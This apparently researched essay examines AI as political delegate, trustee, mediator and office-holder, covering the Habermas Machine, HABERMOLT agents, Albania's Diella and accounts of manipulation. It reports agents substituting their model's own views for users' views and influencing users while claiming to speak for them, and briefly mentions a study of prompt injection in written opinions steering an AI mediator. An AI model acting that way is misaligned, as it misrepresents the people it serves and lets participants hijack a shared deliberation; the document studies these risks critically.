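An AI delegate would need an accurate picture of its user's opinions, and would have no instructions to follow on issues where the user had no opinion. An AI trustee would need good judgement about the user's interests, including which of them matter most. Under Pitkin's standard, the AI would have to explain why it departs from the user's wishes, and the user would need the time to read the explanation and the power to overrule the AI.

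Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles. They used GPT-4o to invent biographies of 100 Americans, then had four models vote for these people on policy proposals. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much the person would benefit from each vote in the short term and the long term. In one version, the software combined these estimates, called utilities, as

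$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term. The trustee votes yes if yes has the higher total.

One resident of the town with the nine-seat council drives to work. The bus scheme would raise her taxes now but might give her quieter roads later. Suppose a model gives a yes vote 30 points for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 60 and 50. If the short term has a weight of $\alpha = 0.8$, yes scores 38 and no scores 58, so the trustee votes no. With $\alpha = 0.2$, yes scores 62 and no scores 52, so it votes yes. The vote changes at $\alpha = 0.4$, so whoever chooses $\alpha$ decides her vote.

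The researchers also recorded how each model voted by default, without a particular voter to represent. These default votes leaned liberal on contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage. When the trustee gave heavy weight to the long term, its votes moved towards the model's default, especially when it represented Republicans or people on low incomes.

| Invented voters | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
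|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On issues where experts largely agree, long-term trustees usually voted more often with the experts. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues treat this as a potential benefit of trustees. But the models' defaults matched expert opinion on all these issues, so the trustees' votes may just reflect those defaults here too. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees served their interests.

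The models are no longer current, but newer ones could easily have the same problem. A trustee model can describe its own default opinion as the voter's long-term interest, and a voter who sees only her own agent's reasoning can't tell that it gives thousands of other people the same advice.

### A mediator with no career to protect

Politicians who propose a compromise risk looking weak to their own side, and their rivals have reason to suspect a trick. An AI mediator has no seat to defend. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist of deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with small groups, usually of five people:

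1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to decide which drafts to show the group.
5. The group members rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the winner.
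6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again.

The election uses a ranked-choice rule such as the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the statements beat each other in a circle, as the council's plans did, the method compares how strong the victories were.

In a comparison across 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. But the human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional.

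Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This did not happen when people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from AI. The machine's clearest advantage is that it takes seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

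Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured how much each side's opinions contributed to the wording, to test whether a system designed to win approval would write whatever the majority wants. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the criticisms. Members still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

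The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

People can endorse a statement without giving anything up. All three groups on the council might endorse a statement that the town needs both homes and buses, then vote as before. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a critic named Volpe raises a broader philosophical objection, that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think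 the process was fair. That is a reasonable defence of using the machine to summarise a debate, but a coalition needs its members to give something up, which the experiments did not ask anyone to do.

An AI mediator can favour some participants even though it has no career to advance. Its designers choose the voting rule, which determines how much weight a small minority's views get. Participants may also try to take control of it. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to study how prompt injection in written opinions could promote one view or suppress another. How well these attacks worked depended on the balance of opinion in the group and the style of argument.

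*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They judged the idea without seeing what such a system produces, so some might change their minds after trying it.

### Deliberation among thousands

In the early 2000s, people in the United States began to question whether the system for allocating donated kidneys was fair. Patients, doctors and other experts took part in public consultations that led to a better system, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues use this case to show that deliberation is valuable but slow. They connect it to political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma": it is hard to include everyone, give everyone an equal say and have people think carefully about the issue, all at once. A referendum does the first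 two but not the third, while a citizens' assembly gives its members equal time to think but leaves out almost everyone else.

One proposal is to use the Habermas Machine in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 online tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This would produce 111 statements, and residents could check at each stage whether their own view was still included. If the machine instead combined all 1,000 opinions at once, people would find it hard to tell whether it had invented some of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that statements for very large groups could become short and bland, and nobody has yet shown that the staged version avoids this.

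Staging doesn't reduce the time each resident must spend. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that tries to solve this by having AI agents take part in debates for people. Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in writing. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose its own. The site uses the Schulze method to combine all the agents' rankings, and recalculates the result whenever someone adds a statement or edits their agent's work. A weekly email shows each user the action by their agent that another AI considers most likely to have misrepresented them.

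By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions from 140 debates. The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745 within a debate, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

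These figures are only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. Users of the site may actually agree with each other, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. But two-thirds of the people in a debate would probably not have opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents reflected the model's own tendencies instead of what they knew about their users.

Users could have corrected their agents, but of the 91 whose opinions came through agents hosted on the site, only eight ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's memory affects future debates but not the opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. The more an agent does for its user, the more work it takes to fix a mistake. By Pitkin's standard, an agent like this is hardly a representative, because its user rarely responds to what it does.

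The site also faces a problem familiar to anyone who has drafted a coalition agreement. Statements that name who should act and by when give people something to disagree with. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two other AI models judge the results. The method that best matched the agents' views produced fairly general statements. Asking a model to be specific made the statement more useful to a policymaker but less representative of the agents' views.

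### A proxy for every voter

Schneier and Sanders propose a personal political proxy that would combine most of these uses. It would learn a citizen's views from her past votes and conversations, and would ask her when it was unsure of her view on a new question. At first it would advise her on how to vote. More speculatively, she could authorise it to vote for her, and millions of proxies could one day make laws together, as in César Hidalgo's scheme. Lavi (2025) makes a similar proposal in *One Person, One Bot*, in which each citizen decides how much freedom to give her agent and when to step in.

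Proxies could bring bargaining into direct democracy. Voters in a referendum can usually choose only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of a detail in its wording, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. Legislators can amend a bill, trade support and vote again, and Schneier and Sanders think proxies could give voters some of the same flexibility. Proxies might trade votes on their users' behalf, though none of the three systems above has tested this.

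Lavi admits that leaders would have to set up a system that takes away their own power, which few are likely to want. Privacy is another concern, because a proxy would hold a record of how its user votes. Lavi replies that many people already share their politics on social media. This is a weak answer, since a secret ballot protects people who have good reason to keep their views from an employer or a relative.

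A proxy would also have to predict its user's answers to questions she has never considered. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes agents that were built from interviews with real people and then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and the agent matches 68%, it scores 0.85. The interview-based agents scored 0.83, or 0.86 with survey data added. Agents given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so the interviews added less than one might expect.

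Other tests give lower numbers, partly because they don't adjust for people's inconsistency. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model given people's earlier survey answers predicted about 56–57% of their other answers exactly, or about 62–63% with a better method of choosing which earlier answers to use. That might be accurate enough to suggest a vote, but it would be a poor basis for casting one without asking the person.

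Even these tests compare agents with answers that people could give. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, studied household energy management, a subject on which few people have firm views. Twelve British participants each helped design an agent, corrected its description of them and tested it on example questions. Ten strongly agreed that it represented their preferences well.

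Fell then gave the participants and their agents new questions. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's and expressed stronger opinions. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents never did. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan and the user opposed it. Users worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about benefits to the grid. With only 12 people, the study can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that people can be confident in an agent that is wrong about them.

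Having the proxy ask its user when it is unsure may not solve this, because the question can shape the answer. Some of Fell's participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it. One had favoured a discount that would encourage people to use less power at certain times. The agent wrote about households that couldn't easily cut their use, and the participant decided it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have helped this participant think, but an agent that influences its user's view and then reports that view as the user's own is no longer acting as a delegate.

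A user who leaves debates to her proxy might also lose chances to change her mind. Schneier and Sanders warn that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so citizens who let proxies argue for them could lose the ability to do it. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers limited reassurance. People changed their preferred budget by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining the discussion, and by 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. But participants had just been interviewed on the topic and rated the process while it was under way, so they were still involved when an agent spoke for them. The experiment also had no group that filled in the budget twice without a discussion or an agent, so some of the change may have been second thoughts.

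HABERMOLT's users were absent while their agents debated, but Low and colleagues could not tell whether the debates changed any user's mind. When a user edits an opinion, the site doesn't record whether the agent got it wrong or the user now thinks differently. A better test would be to randomly assign people to debate an issue themselves, read a summary of their agent's debate, or do neither, then ask them all for their views a month later.

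Voters wouldn't debate many decisions even if they had no proxy. Most never discuss the rules for charging electric cars with anyone, so a proxy that handled such questions would take away few chances to change their minds. But these are also the questions on which voters are least likely to have a view for the proxy to predict.

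## Would political outcomes produced by AI be legitimate?

Even if an AI proxy voted exactly as its user would have, or an AI broker found a trade that left most of a town better off, people on the losing side could still ask why they should accept the result. That is a question about legitimacy, and whether good performance answers it depends on where the right to rule comes from. The main objections to AI in politics have good replies as long as a person approves what the AI does, but the replies are much weaker when the AI decides by itself. No country has clearly tried that yet, including Albania, whose constitutional court found in 2026 that the "minister" Diella is only a computer program.

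### Good results or proper authority

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman divides philosophers who defend democracy into two groups. Instrumentalists value it for its results, because democracies tend to respect rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. Non-instrumentalists think democracy has value apart from its results, for example because it treats citizens as equals. If only results matter, a government earns the right to rule by ruling well. Otherwise, that right also depends on how the government gained its power and how it uses it.

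| Role | If legitimacy comes from results | If legitimacy comes from authority and its use |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | It should leave voters better informed, or lead them to better choices | It should speak for someone entitled to campaign, and opponents should have a fair chance to reply |
| Coalition broker | Its deals should do more good than harm, counting people outside the deal | Its principal should authorise or ratify each deal, and a proper majority should vote for it |
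| Office-holder | It should hold the office if it would govern better than a person | The public should give it the office by an accepted procedure, and be able to take it away |

The two views can lead to different judgments about the trades in the council of nine. Someone who cares only about results would approve of the trade between A and C, which raised the council's total, and reject the one between B and C, which lowered it, no matter who arranged them. Someone who cares about authority would ask whether the councillors agreed to each trade and whether five of them voted for it. Both trades could pass that test, but neither would if an AI broker had committed councillors without their knowledge.

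Few people hold either view in a pure form. A council would lose some of its claim to obedience if it followed every rule but bankrupted the town, or if it governed competently but cancelled elections.

### The argument for rule by competence

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends rule by competence in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he compares voters to a jury. Jurors wrong a defendant if they convict without considering the evidence, because the state will enforce their verdict. The state also enforces voters' choices on people who didn't make them, so Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government. One of his suggestions, which would suit an AI well, is that a government could collect people's votes, backgrounds and scores on a test of political knowledge, then estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed.

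Lechterman discusses "data democracy", a related idea from the writer Jamie Susskind in which the government learns what people want from their purchases, travel and online activity. These records are much more detailed than a vote every few years. But someone who spends her evenings scrolling through bad news may not want more of it, and some of what people do want is unreasonable, such as power over others. Data collection also leaves out public debate, which is how many people find out what they think.

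An "algocrat", Lechterman's name for an AI ruler, would get around some of these problems because it wouldn't have to do what people want. It would read everything in digital form, from Confucius to restaurant menus, and decide for itself what justice requires and which preferences deserve weight. The argument for giving it power goes roughly like this:

1. A government's right to rule depends only on its results.
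2. An AI could get better results than elected politicians.
3. Its makers could fix the faults that would make it dangerous, such as bias and vulnerability to hacking.
4. So people should hand political decisions over to it.

Lechterman thinks a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept the conclusion as a moral obligation once the faults were fixed, though he does not endorse it himself. He takes this as a reason to examine more closely why democracy matters.

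The philosopher David Estlund rejects the first premise. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to command them. A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it. Brennan's jury is a partial answer, because a patient who eats badly harms mainly himself, while careless voters harm other people. The jury example shows that voters have duties to each other, but not who may take over when they neglect them.

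The second premise is hard to test fully. The town could check whether an AI predicted bus journey times better than its councillors did. But nobody can check in the same way whether shorter journeys are worth higher taxes, because that is what the council disagrees about. An AI that ruled on such questions would need priorities, and someone would have to choose or accept them. Predicting well is therefore a good reason to listen to an AI adviser, but a much weaker reason to let it decide.

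Defenders of democracy often appeal to equality, arguing that giving some people more power than others implies that they are wiser or matter more. Lechterman suspects that this argument fails against an "algocrat", or AI ruler, which would not live among us or expect privileges as a dictator might. He may concede too much, since the people who built and maintained the system would still live among us and could have far more influence over it than anyone else.

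He finds more promise in the idea that people have an interest in making their own laws. Under an algocrat, they might live well but still feel alienated from a society they had no part in shaping. But he admits that it is unclear how much this interest should count, and that many people might give up making their own laws for a large reduction in injustice. For example, someone whose town has had contaminated water for ten years might reasonably care more about getting clean water than about who authorised the repairs.

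In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions need procedures that people can understand and take part in to be legitimate, and that reliance on algorithms makes both harder. This problem arises well before anyone builds an AI that governs. People could insist on checking everything the algorithms do, but they would then lose much of the benefit of using them. They could also try to keep up by using better tools of their own, but Danaher doubts that this would be enough.

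His argument shows a limit to ratification, the approval of a deal by a human principal before it becomes binding. A councillor can easily understand a trade of houses for buses and refuse it. If an AI broker hands her a coalition agreement with 2,000 connected items an hour before the deadline, she can still refuse it but has little chance to judge it. Her signature would make the agreement legally valid, but it wouldn't show that she had much control over it.

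### Holding someone to account

People who live under a decision should be able to demand an explanation from whoever made it, and penalize them if the explanation is bad. An AI can produce an explanation, but it has no salary to lose, and as far as anyone knows, prison or disgrace would mean nothing to it. Critics conclude that AI should not hold power over people.

The usual reply is that an AI's principal can be accountable in its place. This works well when the AI drafts or advocates. A candidate whose bot lies to voters can lose votes or face a lawsuit, so she has good reason to check the bot's claims beforehand. The reply also works when the AI brokers a deal, if its principal has time to read the deal before ratifying it.

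Holding the person who appointed an AI responsible for its decisions works less well when it makes thousands of them in office. That person may not have foreseen any particular decision, and punishing someone for what they could not foresee or prevent seems unfair. But voters already blame ministers for mistakes by officials the ministers have never met, and a politician who chooses to delegate to software could accept the same risk.

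The comparison with ministers is only partly reassuring. Human officials also worry about their own careers, and one may refuse an improper order or tell a newspaper about it. If software replaces them, the minister becomes the only person whose career is at risk. Voters can remove her only at an election, when they also have to consider taxes, hospitals and the rest of her government's record.

Accountability also serves to prevent repeated mistakes, not just to punish them, and engineers may be able to retrain or switch off an AI more easily than voters can remove a mayor. The objection therefore does not rule out every use of AI in government, but it does mean that someone with the power to correct the system must have a personal reason to do so.

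On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His point about personhood doesn't depend on religion. If the law treated an AI minister as a person, a government could blame it for a disastrous contract, and the victims would have to sue a defendant with no money of its own. But the decisions he listed are unusually grave, so his position would still allow AI to do much ordinary political work.

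### Getting permission from voters

On the authority view, nobody may make binding decisions for other people without their authorisation, and nobody has elected the AI. Voters could authorise it by approving an AI office-holder in a referendum, or by electing a person who promised to follow its decisions. Voters are already allowed to elect a foolish mayor, so it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to choose a capable AI.

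This is a strong reply, but a valid authorisation would have to meet some conditions. Voters would need to know what they were choosing, which is harder with an AI mayor than a human one because a company might replace the underlying model several times in one term. Even two versions of GPT-4o differed in accuracy and persuasiveness, so a change of version can matter a great deal. A new version might need new approval, or at least a public test.

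Voters would also have to be able to reverse the decision. People who lose an election have some reason to accept the result because they can try again at the next one. If a town dismissed its planners and let an AI run everything for ten years, residents might keep the legal right to remove it but no longer have anyone who knew how to do the work. Permission that people can't withdraw in practice gives much weaker authority, especially over those who voted against it and those who were too young to vote.

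Authorisation is simpler for personal delegates, because each citizen can give or withdraw her own permission. But a citizen who lets her delegate vote on bus timetables hasn't obviously authorised it to vote on assisted dying, even if she ticked a box that said "all local and national issues".

### Reasons from someone with a stake

A councillor who raises taxes pays them too. Some critics think this matters to legitimacy because those who decide for others owe them reasons, and the reasons should come from someone who will share in the results. An AI doesn't share in them, since it doesn't take the bus or breathe the air beside a new road.

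Lawyers and civil servants often act without a stake of this kind. A lawyer can argue for a tenant without renting a home, and people expect a judge to withdraw from a case in which she has a personal interest. A mediator with no stake may be more trustworthy for the same reason. The objection is weak for advocates and brokers because they present the reasons of a principal who does have a stake.

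Legislators, unlike judges, decide which interests to sacrifice, and living under their own laws gives them some reason to be careful. An AI might also overlook burdens that anyone who bore them would notice immediately, as the agents in Fell's energy study seem to have done with car charging. Interviews and public hearings could reveal many of these burdens. They would help less if the AI's stated reasons did not produce its decision, a problem that human politicians share.

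Childless politicians vote on schools, and elderly ones vote on pensions that will be paid long after their deaths, so it would be a mistake to reject AI office-holders only because they wouldn't have to live with the laws they pass. But a legislature in which no member had to live with any of its laws would be new. The examples of lawyers and judges don't show that it would work, because both work within laws that other people made.

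### Buying a louder voice

Political equality requires that citizens have one vote each and a reasonably equal chance to influence what others think. If money buys persuasive AI, the rich can influence more people. The standard reply is that cheap models will spread this power. This reply has some merit, since training can make a small free model as persuasive as some commercial ones. A tenants' group can now produce arguments that once required a professional.

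The group still has to get people to listen. Suppose one campaign has $1 million, its rival has $100,000, and persuading a voter costs either of them $100 without AI and $48 with it, as Chen and colleagues estimate.

| Cost per persuaded voter | Richer campaign | Poorer campaign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| $75 | 13,333 | 1,333 | 12,000 |
| $48 | 20,833 | 2,083 | 18,750 |

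The richer campaign still persuades ten times as many people, but its lead in voters grows. This calculation assumes that each extra voter costs the same. A campaign probably reaches the voters who are easiest to persuade first, which would help the poorer side. The two campaigns may also win back some of each other's converts. But the figures give no reason to expect that cheaper persuasion alone would make influence more equal.

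Cheap AI probably helps most where reaching people costs little. A tenant can use a good AI tool to draft a submission to her council as polished as a developer's, and officials may have to read both. In advertising or a text-messaging campaign, the developer can pay to reach more people, so the two sides could remain very unequal even with equally good software.

The objection applies to human persuasion too, since rich campaigns have always hired better consultants and bought more advertising. It therefore mainly supports spending limits or public funding for poorer groups, and gives little reason to ban AI advocates but allow television advertisements.

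### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, named after the Albanian word for "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find public services on the government website e-Albania. Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Its avatar, a smiling woman in traditional dress, had the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha.

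On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new government. It would handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which has long been one of the most corrupt parts of the country's government. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

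President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 people on 15 September, and Diella was not among them. Instead, a decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". According to DW, every member of Albania's Council of Ministers must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a program. So the accountability objection had a legal answer from the start, because Rama was responsible for Diella.

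Three days later, Diella addressed parliament in a video. The opposition walked out after it said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, argued that Rama had created a distraction. The opposition ended up arguing with an avatar while it was disputing the election that had just kept him in power.

Diella probably never decided anything. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data, code or human supervision. Four months later, Shehu still found no public evidence that it made decisions by itself, in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). Rama nevertheless took Diella to a conference in Berlin, where the avatar described AI teams in every ministry. He joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", as Tirana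 Times reports in *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Loyalty to the prime minister seems at odds with Diella's role, which is to keep his government honest.

In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes allegations that they steered contracts to friendly companies and used threats to keep competitors out. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony that the agency behind an anti-corruption minister was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging by Diella's first anniversary.

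These allegations are about people and don't show that Diella's output was corrupt. But they weaken a common argument for AI office-holders, which is that they are hard to bribe. Lechterman lists this among the attractions of automated politicians. Someone who wants a contract doesn't have to bribe the software if he can bribe a person who writes the tender's requirements or controls the data. It is also unknown whether Diella made procurement any cleaner, so there is little to support its legitimacy on the results view.

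### The court's answer

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees about the virtual minister, Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. The party's parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, dismissed Diella as propaganda.

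On 8 October 2026 a majority of the court rejected the request. The court called the question new and laid down the principle that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) gives the text of the announcement, in which the judges considered three possible ways of reviewing the decrees and found that none was open to them.

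The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the 39 members were neither party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can check whether a constitutional official is eligible for office, but it found no such official in this case. The decrees therefore stay in force, as *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) notes.

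The full judgment followed on 9 November. The court describes Diella as an AI program that has no legal capacity or rights and that the state uses to process procurement data. The rules on who may become a minister, and on what other positions ministers may hold, do not apply to it. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed and would have struck the provisions down.

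The opposition had objected that an algorithm cannot be a minister. It lost the case, but the court agreed that Diella is not one. The government may therefore keep using the title, while Diella avoids the checks that a real minister would face. That is tolerable if Diella only processes data. If officials began to approve whatever it recommended, the same legal description would hide a large transfer of power, and Danaher's worry about procedures that nobody can follow would apply. The court's principle would at least give a company that lost a tender a good argument that a human official had to make the decision.

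Bisha's lawsuit raises a different question of permission. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the state use her face and voice for one year, only for the assistant on e-Albania, and that nobody asked her about using them for a minister. She sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company that helped produce the avatar, asking for €1 million and a suspension of the use of her image. The government called the claim baseless. According to Shehu, strangers had been addressing Bisha as "Minister Diella" for months, and she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament. A court was due to consider the suspension on 23 February 2026, and shortly before June Startmag described the dispute as still undecided.

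Rama still supports the project. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that his government created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. As of the November judgment, Diella is a minister in title only, and Rama remains responsible for it.

### Candidates who promised to obey

Other experiments have put AI closer to an election. In all of them a human being would have held the legal power.

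| Case | Who held or sought the position | What the AI was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Steve", Britain, 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman standing for Parliament in Brighton | Talk to voters and collect policy ideas, which local people would score | 179 votes, about 0.3% |
| VIC, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller, standing for mayor of Cheyenne | Make the mayor's decisions, which Miller would carry out | 327 votes, about 3% |
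| Path to Rebirth, Japan, 2025 | A small party with no seats in parliament | Lead the party, with decisions such as how to share its resources among members | Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, became the AI's human assistant |

VIC had by far the largest role on paper. Miller promised to let the chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology, make the decisions, and to carry them out himself. If he had won, voters would have authorised the arrangement more clearly than anyone authorised Diella. But his promise had no legal force. He could have refused an instruction from VIC to close the fire station, and if he had signed the order, the town could have held him responsible, even though he had promised not to use his own judgement.

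Endacott's plan involved people at more points, since residents would have scored the proposals and he would have cast the votes. The Japanese party gave its AI some authority over internal matters but did not let it direct members' political activities. A party can organise itself more or less as it likes, because members who dislike an AI leader can leave much more easily than residents can leave a town.

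### Do people want AI politicians?

In the 2021 survey by Lechterman's university, a narrow majority of Europeans (51%) supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman adds that support was above 75% in China, but only 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. The survey came before ChatGPT, when most people had never had a long conversation with an AI, so it is weak evidence of what they think now. The more recent German study of AI-assisted deliberation found that people were reluctant to give AI even a much smaller role.

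People who answered yes to the survey question could also have meant very different things. A respondent might have wanted fewer corrupt politicians, or a better system for handling permits, without wanting a program to set taxes. "At least some politicians" could mean one unpopular minister or half of parliament.

Votes are a tougher test of public support than surveys. Almost a third of Britons liked the idea in 2021, but about one voter in 300 chose AI Steve three years later. The comparison is a little unfair, because unknown independent candidates nearly always do badly and Endacott's AI was primitive by current standards. A more useful survey would describe a particular job, such as scoring bids for a road contract, and specify who could overrule the system. People who support using AI for that job may still want a human to decide whether to build the road.

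## When does political persuasion by an AI become manipulation?

Voters give a politician authority by choosing her for their own reasons. If someone manipulates them into that choice, it gives her much less authority, even if the votes are counted correctly. The line between persuasion and manipulation therefore matters, but researchers disagree about where to draw it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Under all the main philosophical accounts, an AI advocate may make an honest case, and under nearly all of them, lying is wrong. The accounts differ on true statements that mislead or overwhelm people, and current models are very good at producing both kinds.

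### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to another person's power to decide, and a coercer takes away the acceptable alternatives. A manipulator exploits a weakness in how the person decides, without the person noticing. For example, Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary total. The drivers didn't have to believe anything false for this to work, because people dislike stopping just short of a goal.

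However, a lot of manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides neither the method nor the aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. The same would be true of a campaign bot that texted a voter every evening until she promised her support.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argued instead, in 1996, that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it goes to something that matters little to the choice. This explains why Iago's treatment of Othello counts as manipulation, since he tricks Othello into false beliefs and groundless jealousy. It doesn't explain why emotional blackmail does. A man who tells his sister that he will stop speaking to her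 if she votes for the housing scheme may leave her with accurate beliefs, including about him.

On the third account, manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking. If "bypass" is taken that literally, hardly anything counts as manipulation, because even the target of a guilt trip thinks about what to do. If it covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, then showing a graphic film about texting while driving is manipulation, and so is dressing smartly for an interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly concludes that, for AI, the criterion misses some manipulation, includes some innocent influence, and is harder to measure than hidden influence.

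Some philosophers count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation, along with trickery. This account covers nagging and blackmail, but it doesn't explain what pressure and trickery have in common.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how they were influenced, and it damages their ability to decide for themselves even if they decide well. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm, for example when a parent follows sound advice about a nutritious meal and the child turns out to be allergic to it. Manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm.

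The distinction is especially useful in politics, because people who disagree about a housing scheme also disagree about whether building it would be a harm, but they may still agree that a campaign shouldn't trick anyone into supporting it. El-Sayed and colleagues also define manipulative AI output by its likely effect on people's decisions rather than by the AI's intent, which avoids the difficult question of whether language models have intentions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both harms by looking for manipulative cues in a model's messages and testing how far people's beliefs and behaviour change.

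### Four replies to one resident

A resident has asked group A's AI advocate whether the new housing will make her street noisier. Suppose the scheme would build 80 homes, 25 of them at reduced rents, and a consultant's report expects more traffic noise on her street. The advocate could send any of four replies:

- An accurate and complete reply gives the report's conclusion, then explains why group A thinks the homes are worth the noise.
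- An accurate but selective reply mentions the quiet road surface, the ban on weekend building work and the 25 cheaper homes, but not the report's conclusion.
- An accurate but copious reply makes 40 true claims about rents, drainage, school places and traffic, with the report's conclusion somewhere in the middle.
- A false reply cites a report that found her street would become quieter.

| Reply | Is it hidden influence? | Does it induce a faulty mental state? | Does it bypass reason? |
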